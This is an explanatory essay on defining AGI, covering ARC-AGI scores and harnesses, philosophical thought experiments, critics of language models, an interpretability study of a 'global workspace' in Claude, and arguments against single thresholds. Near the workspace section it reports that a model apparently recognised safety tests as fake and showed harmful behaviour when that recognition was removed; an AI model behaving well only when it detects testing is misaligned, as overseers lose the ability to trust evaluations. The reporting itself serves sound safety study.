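Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, to go with his definition. To keep systems from scoring well through extensive training or built-in solutions, each task is different, each gives only a few examples, and testers keep some tasks private. The tasks use no language and assume only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or early infancy, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small collections can be counted.

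| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Infer a rule from about three pairs of coloured grids, then apply it to a new grid | The same, but with several steps or interacting rules | Work out an unfamiliar game, including its goal, by playing it |
| Human baseline | Three people with high IQs, at least one of whom solved each task | More than 400 untrained people | Ten members of the public per game, at least two of whom finished it |
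| Early score | About 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Later score | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The history of ARC-AGI-1 is good evidence that AI models can become more skilled without getting better at learning. From 2019 to 2024, language models improved at most benchmarks as their makers added data and computing power, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores barely rose. Models that answer without reasoning first still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores rose when developers let systems adapt during the test, either by training briefly on the examples in each puzzle or by reasoning at length before answering.

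People take about five minutes on each ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 seconds on the original. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent in 2026, about level with the previous best. The contest limited entrants' computing power, so the rise from 24 to 90 per cent somewhat exaggerates the progress.

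Some of this progress may also come from training on similar puzzles rather than from a better ability to learn. A developer can have a model generate puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this until millions of puzzles cover almost everything the test might contain. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both grid versions, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a task. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the testers had given the model only numbers and had not mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had learned the format, but not how much of its score came from that.

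### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover what counts as winning. There are 135 games, 110 of them private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so practising on the public set should help less than it did before.

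The score depends on how many moves a system needs the first time it plays a game. For each level, testers divide the number of moves a typical successful person took by the number the system took, and square the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because players must combine what they learned in earlier ones.

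The foundation's usual summary, "Humans can solve 100 per cent", means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an average person would score 100. The baseline for each level is the median among only those who completed it. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. A score of 100 is therefore a demanding standard for "human-level", much as a perfect score is in *A Definition of AGI*.

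The baseline also changed soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* says the original baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25 per cent. In the April revision of the foundation's paper, which uses the median, the same model leads with 0.50 per cent. On either baseline, the best systems of March 2026 could hardly play. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent.

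### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's September results. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes down. It scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense a long history into a summary when space runs out.

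These features mattered more than reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with the setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had found the same pattern in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. At that time the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

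Chollet considers such settings fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose features open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the Sol figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

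On that comparison, Astra at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here even after machines could finish the games. On 28 October 2026, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the September scores.

The score counts moves but not money, however. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The score also leaves out everything Astra learned before the first move. Chollet's formula would count that knowledge against Astra, but ARC-AGI-3 can only try to make it useless by using unfamiliar games.

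### Why a near-perfect score is not proof

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove that anyone had built AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most of what people learn to do. Someone who quickly works out a puzzle game may still be slow to learn nursing, where the consequences of a mistake can take days to appear and there is often no clear sign that a task is complete.

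*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC Prize's test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Because ordinary people manage these tests without practice, a low score is strong evidence that a system lacks some human ability to learn. A system that scores well has closed that particular gap but may still have others. ARC Prize is already looking for the next gap, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation.

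Another possibility is that developers have again trained for the format. Anthropic finished Claude Opus 5 after the design of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The model did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though it can't show what Anthropic used. Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it until someone runs a comparable test.

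Chollet himself called it "highly speculative" in 2019 that a system that solved ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He compared this hope with the earlier belief that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. Testing whether he was right to hope would require having systems that do well on ARC-AGI try to learn ordinary work.

### Learning a new job as one of the tasks

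Those trials suggest that supporters of definitions by work could reply by adding learning a new job to the list of tasks. Some have already done something similar. The MTAIR project counts tasks that machines can learn quickly by human standards, and Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among their metacognitive tasks. Chollet also leaves room for this, because he says that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless it is a "meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks.

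The definition has to make learning compulsory. If learning were just another item on the list, with 5 per cent of the weight, and the required share were 90 per cent, the frozen machine would pass with 95. The definition also has to use jobs that the system's makers did not know about, so that they cannot train the system for them in advance, as developers may have done with ARC. And it has to limit the training. A fair test might give the machine and a human recruit the same manual, supervisor and six weeks, then compare their work.

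With these conditions, the two definitions classify each imaginary machine the same way. The frozen machine fails because it learns nothing in the six weeks. The machine with no trade passes if the definition counts jobs it can learn as fast as a person can. But if the definition is meant to predict next year's wages, it may be reasonable to exclude a machine that would take years to qualify as a doctor.

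The frozen machine would probably soon stop meeting even an ordinary definition based on work. Real jobs involve remembering new customers, following changed rules and using replacement software, so a year-long trial would include a lot of learning that a one-day test would miss. The machine's makers could retrain it every month, and an employer might not care who did the learning as long as the work was good. Chollet would care, because the ability to adapt would then belong to the makers and the machine together.

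Prior knowledge is harder to deal with. A language model may master an unfamiliar job in six weeks because it learns efficiently, or because it has read so much that little about the job is new to it. Both cases count equally under a definition by work, but the widely read model scores lower on Chollet's measure. Most employers can ignore the difference, but it matters to a forecaster who wants to know how a system will cope with jobs that don't exist yet, because reading helps only with work that resembles something already written down. Testers could separate the two cases by giving the system increasingly unfamiliar jobs, but they would need to find jobs that are new to a machine that has read most of the internet and that people can still learn in six weeks.

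## The case for requiring a certain architecture

A tester who runs out of jobs that are new to a well-read machine might look inside it instead. A definition by architecture makes this inspection compulsory, however good the system's work is. People who want such a requirement may be making any of three claims:

- Meaning: the structure is part of what "intelligence" means, so a machine without it is not intelligent even if it does everything a person does.
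- Necessity: in practice, no machine will reach human-level performance without the structure.
- Evidence: finding the structure is a reason to expect that a system will keep working in conditions nobody has tested.

Thought experiments can support the claim about meaning because they show how people use a word. The claim about necessity is a prediction, and a single human-level machine without the structure would refute it. The claim about evidence is weaker, and could be true even if intelligent machines do not need the structure.

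*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain. It lists 23 structural constraints on general intelligence, including that a system's symbols must connect to something other than more symbols. Bakshi keeps a constraint only if a system without the required property would fall short of that capacity, so the constraints are predictions about what such systems will fail to do rather than part of the definition. These predictions are hard to establish because, as Bakshi acknowledges, human intelligence is the only example available, and some of its features may be accidents.

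### A machine that looks up every answer

The best-known argument about meaning is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and storing the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would pass an hour of Turing's imitation game, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He credits the programmers with any cleverness it shows, as Chollet does with Deep Blue.

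Nobody could build this machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the list has (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but the judge's 50 sentences would still vary, which leaves (10^15)^50 = 10^750 conversations.

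Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a definition has to hold even in physically impossible cases. He also gives an example that anyone could try. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but people stop admiring him when they learn how he does it.

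One way to resist Block's argument is to require that an intelligent system avoid an exponential explosion of search, which the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought was the task of intelligence. This condition would disqualify the lookup machine, but Block answers that it concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine. The condition may also be wrong, since people might only postpone the explosion long enough to get through a normal conversation, and a lookup machine with some memory-saving tricks might do the same.

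In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another philosopher argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had considered one possible weakness in that behaviour, which is that the machine would know nothing about events after its programmers finished. He points out that the same is true of an intelligent castaway. That seems a good answer about news, since ignorance of recent events is different from stupidity.

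Even if Block is right, his argument gives little support to a definition by architecture. He rules out one kind of process without requiring any other. If Martians behaved as we do but processed information very differently, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He says his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

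That a full lookup machine cannot be built also matters more to an employer than to a philosopher, because no company will ever hire one by mistake. A much smaller table is a real danger, since a model that has memorised the answers to a fixed exam is much like one. But the number of rows needed grows extremely fast as tasks become longer and more open-ended. A sufficiently broad definition based on work therefore excludes lookup machines in practice without mentioning what is inside them.

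### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules, matching symbols by shape, and passes back answers so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

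The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders can reply that he would be running a second mind that he has no access to, much as he has no access to the processes that keep him upright.

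The robot reply adds cameras and limbs so that the symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle says that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols. According to the brain simulator reply, a program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thinks this would copy the wrong thing, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet.

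Searle's argument depends on whether a system can understand something that none of its parts understands. He asks us to look for understanding in the man and, finding none, to conclude that there is none in the room. But no single neuron understands Chinese either, so the same method would find no understanding in a Chinese speaker. The thought experiment shows that the man can give perfect answers without understanding Chinese, but not that the whole system lacks understanding.

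Searle accepts that a machine could think, since he regards the brain as a machine. But he requires such a machine to duplicate the brain's causal powers. This is stricter than any requirement about software, because two computers running the same program could differ in their physical powers. Nobody has identified the powers he means, so nobody can check a machine for them.

Searle also stipulates that the room does its job excellently, so a company that needed someone to answer letters in Chinese could rely on it completely. He accepts what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls "weak AI", the view that computers can usefully simulate thought. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a machine that lacks understanding to do worse work, so someone forecasting AI's effect on jobs can accept all of it without changing their forecast.

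### What critics think language models lack

Other critics do expect AI without the required architecture to do worse work. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asks how a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He answers that the teenager already has a world model, and so doesn't have to turn the wheel near a cliff to predict that it would end badly.

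LeCun proposes an architecture with a separate module for each part of this process. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores how bad those results would be. The actor then adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost is low. The world model makes its predictions in an abstract form that leaves out irrelevant detail, much as a driver predicts that the car ahead will brake but not how the leaves beside the road will move.

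A language model has no such modules. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a talk in March 2023, LeCun argued that this makes long answers unreliable because small errors compound. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of making the answer wrong, only about 0.7 per cent of 500-token answers would be correct.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues for hybrid systems in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He would combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which store explicit facts and apply rules to variables. "The output is the same as the input" is such a rule, and anyone who grasps it can apply it to any input. Marcus trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, which end in 1, it failed to copy the last digit. He thinks reliable AI also needs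 a large stock of knowledge, ways to reason with it, and internal models of the people, objects and events it deals with.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system that is given only text has no way to learn meaning, because it has the language but no access to what the speaker intends.

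"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the example of a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other person reports that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

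### Predictions and their outcomes

Several specific predictions have failed. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 handled such questions easily the following year. Language models also now give usable advice about bears and sticks. LeCun's calculation about long answers leaves out corrections, which models can make when they reason at length. GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, which take long sequences of moves, and it could not have done so if every error had been impossible to recover from.

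Marcus's predictions were more accurate when he said a system would be unreliable than when he said it would lack an ability. In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, he published a list of predictions about it. He expected it to still state falsehoods fluently, and it did. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a low mark for retrieving facts, which shows that the problem outlasted GPT-4. But Marcus also predicted that nobody would be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs. OpenAI introduced a feature for doing this in June 2023, and agents that use software now depend on such connections.

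One of Marcus's predictions is still open. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by the end of 2029 AI would be able to do fewer than three of five things: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet, but it is a good model for a prediction because it has a deadline and a required number of successes.

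Other claims are too vague to judge. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) does not say which measurement would stop improving, so its critics can point to rising scores and its defenders to persistent errors. LeCun has often said that AI is not yet as clever as a cat, but the comparison depends on which tasks one chooses, since a language model can write programs but cannot jump onto a shelf. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning has a similar problem once a model answers the question about the bear. They could reply that the model still doesn't understand its answer, but this turns a prediction about behaviour into a claim about what "understand" means.

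The failed predictions show that people who knew a lot about how language models work were poor at predicting from the design what the models would be unable to do. That is a reason to leave a design's supposed limits out of the definition. The failures don't refute the claim that human-level AI needs a world model or symbolic rules, since only a human-level machine without them could do that.

### Whether these are still language models

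Bender and Koller were writing about systems trained only on text. Developers now also train models on images and sound. They also run the code that models write for programming problems and reinforce whatever works, so the models learn from what the code does as well as from how it looks. Bender and Koller had already allowed that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data included something beyond form, and gave the example of computer code accompanied by tests of what it should do.

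Marcus can also claim some of the credit, because a harness that lets a model write and run a Python program joins a neural network to a symbolic system. In July 2025 he argued in a post called *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the success of such systems supports the case for hybrids. But the hybrid he had argued for in 2020 was a more thorough redesign, with explicit knowledge and reasoning at its centre, whereas today's developers mostly give a neural network a tool and let the network control when the tool runs.

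LeCun's objection needs the least adjustment to apply to today's systems, because they still produce tokens one after another. Bakshi describes language models built on the transformer, a neural network design from 2017, as the dominant approach through early 2026. But a model that writes out several plans and compares them before acting does some of what LeCun wanted his actor and world model to do.

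The critics were partly right that text prediction alone would not be enough, or at least developers acted as if it were not. They predicted less accurately how much of the original design would have to be discarded. People can argue indefinitely about whether "language models" have reached human level if one side means the design of 2020 and the other means anything descended from it.

### Equal scores, different failures

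Marcus's copying experiment also illustrates the claim about evidence. Suppose one program copies every digit of a binary number, while another copies every digit except the last and always writes 0 there. Both copy even numbers correctly, so a tester could try 10,000 even numbers without finding any difference. But the second program gets every odd number wrong.

Testing more even numbers would not reveal how the two programs differ on odd ones. Someone who could read the programs would see the difference immediately.

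Studies of whether language models can work out what other people believe may show a similar pattern. Bakshi cites one from 2024 in which GPT-4 models did as well as people or better on most of a large set of standard tests, and another from the same year in which performance fell substantially when researchers reworded the problems to make the models fail. A person and a model could thus get the same score on the standard tests by different means, and only the person might still do well on the reworded problems. Bakshi considers the evidence unresolved, partly because most researchers who reported high scores did not test for this.

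Knowing a system's structure doesn't guarantee that it will work in new conditions either. Someone who learned to drive in a hot, dry country has a world model, but it may be wrong about ice. And a tester who thinks of trying odd numbers can discover that a program fails on them without seeing its code. Looking inside a system is most valuable when nobody knows which conditions to try, or when trying them would be dangerous.

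### Looking for a workspace in Claude

An evaluator can identify a designed structure, such as LeCun's set of modules, from a system's design documents. Those documents are much less informative for a language model, because training determines what its parts do. A definition by architecture therefore needs a method for finding structures that form during training without anyone designing them.

In the most ambitious attempt so far, reported in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a structure that some neuroscientists consider the basis of conscious access in people. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel outside awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace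 in language models* (2026) contrasts the circuits that control a reader's breathing with a deliberate plan to go shopping, which the reader can describe and reason about. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for that token. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in this vector would affect the model's final layer, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

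*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

- *h*(*l*, *t*) is the vector at layer *l* for the token at position *t*.
- *h*(final, *t*′) is the vector at the final layer for the token at position *t*′, which is the same position or a later one.
- ∂ marks the ratio of a very small change in the final vector to the very small change in the earlier one that caused it.

They used *J*(*l*) to calculate which words a given vector makes the model more likely to output at some point. They call the resulting set of word-related directions the J-space. It shows concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

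The J-space affected reasoning as well as speech. When the researchers replaced "ant" with "spider" in the J-space while the model was working out how many legs the animal had, its answer changed from 6 to 8. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French but could still continue it in Spanish. Suppressing the most active directions hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements, but it reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions that needed several silent reasoning steps.

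They also found three structural signs of a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-space carries abstract content only in a middle band of layers, which starts about a third of the way through the model. Its capacity is limited, with about 25 word directions active at once, and it explains less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. More parts of the model read from and write to these directions than other directions, which resembles broadcasting.

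The resemblance to the brain is incomplete. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the result a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). But they note that the brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, whereas information passes through a language model's layers in one direction. They also wanted evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The Anthropic team then gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers represented both countries in proportion to the blend, but from the start of the middle band of layers the model settled on one. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

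In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues see strong evidence that some representations are widely accessible within the model, but are not convinced that these form a single stream. They note that the method selects directions that influence later output, which could explain part of the apparent broadcasting. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the core results in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose internals outsiders can inspect. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory, but not of all the finer details. His replication is especially useful because Anthropic invited all these comments on a study of its own model.

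Claude would probably pass a definition that required a global workspace if that meant a small set of representations that many processes can use for reasoning and report. It would fail if the definition required separate specialised modules and recurrent loops, which Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found.

The study also gives reasons not to make a workspace the standard. Qwen 3.6 27B seems to have the same kind of working memory, and few people would call a model human-level on that basis. The J-space isn't always necessary for the work either. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, Claude did much better on mathematics problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. They attribute this to the written steps taking over part of the J-space's job. A definition that required the work to be done internally would count against a system that writes out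 its steps.

Inspecting a model can still reveal things that a score would miss. In some of Anthropic's safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. A company could run the original test a thousand times and see only good behaviour, because every run would contain the same clues that it was a test.

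## The case against any single threshold

Definitions based on work, tests, learning and architecture all draw a line between machines that are human-level and those that are not. Aguilera Briones observes that people who say AGI has arrived and people who say it is decades away often cite overlapping evidence. Some researchers conclude that drawing any such line is a mistake that a better definition would not fix.

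### No explosion to observe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They contrast AGI with the nuclear weapon that the Manhattan Project set out to build. The weapon was a sensible milestone because anyone could see whether it had exploded and because it affected the world immediately. They think AGI will have neither property.

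Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about AI's effects on how slowly people adopt new technology. Before AI can change an industry, companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect no sudden change when a system passes some agreed level of ability, and they say that a company's declaration of AGI gives businesses and policymakers no reason to act.

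The stock market's response in September 2026 fits this prediction. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the market did not react to Huang's announcement. This is weak evidence, because investors may have disbelieved him or already priced in the progress he described. A declaration can matter if a contract attaches consequences to it. In a version of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Microsoft would lose some rights to OpenAI's research once an expert panel verified AGI. The clause would cause that loss, rather than anything the machine could do.

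Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AGI marks the point at which people lose control. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. A model may be able to design an experiment, but people decide whether it can order the materials. The distinction is useful, but some capabilities are also ways of gaining power. For example, a system that is very good at breaking into computers may not need anyone to give it access.

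Their explanation for the many definitions of AGI is that people care about its effects but have to define it by properties of the system, and the connection between the two is loose. They find a different fault in each kind of definition:

- Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world as well as the system. If society refuses to let AI run large medical experiments on people, no AI can do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is.
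- Definitions based on internals are hard to apply, because observers fall back on behaviour, and machines keep passing behavioural tests without the humanlike internals.
- Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to raise scores without making the system useful.

The medical example is a weaker objection to defining human-level AI by work than it seems. Human researchers also need permission to experiment on people, so a fair comparison would give them and the AI the same permissions. Morris and colleagues already set legal barriers aside by defining AGI by a system's potential, not its deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to go too far when they add that nobody will know whether a system could automate real work until AI is in use everywhere. They argue that a laboratory cannot recreate the messy conditions of an actual job, but an insurer can run a system alongside its staff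 in one office for a year without waiting for the rest of the industry, although the result may not hold in other offices.

They conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. Brockman allowed for a later judgment when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide and said that people could eventually come to see the model as the arrival of AGI.

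### AGI as a goal for research

A definition can also do harm by giving researchers something to aim at. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: researchers use the same word and appear to share a goal when they do not.
- Bad science: if nobody says in advance what result would count against a claim, almost any result can seem to support it.
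- Presumed neutrality: a definition that looks purely technical can hide a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Their examples include Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence.
- Goal lottery: luck and money can select a goal that has little merit. Researchers sidelined neural networks for decades, while industry bet heavily on expert systems, which are programs built from rules that people write.
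- Generality debt: developers promise a general tool and put off deciding what it is for. Machine learning researchers use "general" in at least eight senses, from doing many tasks to accepting many types of data.
- Exclusion: the people AI will affect, and the experts whose work it is supposed to do, have little say in what researchers pursue. The cost of computing leaves much of the choice to large companies.

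They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps and that others might too. But they think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it offers a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and they doubt that careful wording can overcome the hype around the name.

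A work-based definition that states its tasks, weights and comparator addresses the illusion of consensus and some of the bad science. It also makes its values visible, so critics can object, for example, that the weights ignore unpaid care. But it does not specify who should choose the weights, and it can do little about hype, because few people who read that AGI has arrived will look them up.

Someone can consistently reject AGI as a goal and still use a threshold to describe or predict AI progress. An epidemiologist needs a definition of an epidemic but does not want one to happen. Similarly, someone can forecast when machines will do 90 per cent of office work without thinking researchers should aim for it.

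### General at which tasks?

Majumdar argues formally that generality exists only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of tasks with a weight for each. The central theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar takes one task that a system does well and one that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system then passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all the weight is on the second.

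The proof assumes that the system is better at some tasks than at others, which is true of every person and every known machine. It also allows any distribution of tasks, including one with a single task, and the result depends mostly on this second assumption. But people who ask whether a system is general have more than one task in mind. The verdict might still vary between broad mixtures of tasks, but this proof does not show that.

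Majumdar also proves that if every distribution over a finite list of tasks is allowed, a system's lowest possible average equals its score on its worst task. A system that passes every task on the list will therefore pass whatever the weights are. That standard is independent of the distribution, although Majumdar takes the proof to rule out any such definition of AGI. The HLMI surveys set this standard, which is extremely demanding and still depends on which tasks are on the list.

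Majumdar's proof also does not fully support the claim that an arbitrarily small change of weights can remove AGI status. The claim is true of systems that only just pass, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail 10 per cent of tasks by weight, the proof requires moving more than 10 per cent of the weight to a task the system fails.

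Definitions based on the ability to learn also need to specify a distribution of tasks. No learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible task, so a good learner is always good at learning some particular range of tasks. Chollet accepts this when he limits human-like intelligence to the tasks people can learn.

Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, from computer science, to show that no program can always tell from a system's code whether the system is AGI. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever. When a definition has a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each, testers can run the system and score it.

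Majumdar calls a forecast of AGI a category error if it does not specify the distribution. That is a good objection to "AGI by 2030", but by the same reasoning, a forecast that states its tasks, weights and limits is meaningful. The theorems therefore support writing a fuller definition at least as much as they support giving up on one.

### Why jaggedness makes it worse

These choices matter much more because machines improve unevenly. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people once had some reason to ignore them. If AI had progressed from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, it might have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time. With uneven progress, it may meet those definitions many years apart.

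Suppose, for example, that AI reaches human level in ten equally weighted kinds of work in 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2029, 2033, 2038 and 2045. If the definition of AGI requires more than half of them, AGI arrives in 2026. If it requires 90 per cent, the date is 2038, and if it requires all of them, 2045. By 2045 the system would probably be far ahead of people in many of the other kinds of work, the problem AI Impacts pointed out.

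Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will probably transform a lot of work long before it resembles people in every respect. They also suspect that people disagree about particular models because they have different kinds of work in mind. A programmer and a travel agent may judge the same model differently and both be right about what it can do for them.

Toby Walsh, who had asked about HLMI in his own poll, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* makes the related point that machines, compared with people, have different strengths and weaknesses. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton: "We're building alien beings".

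### A region with blurred edges

A defender of the term "AGI" can accept that it is vague. AGI may be like the Alps, whose edges blur only as one gets near. A driver 300 kilometres away knows which way to go without knowing at which village the mountains begin. On reaching the foothills, the driver may be unsure whether they count as part of the Alps, but that would be an odd reason to conclude that the Alps don't exist.

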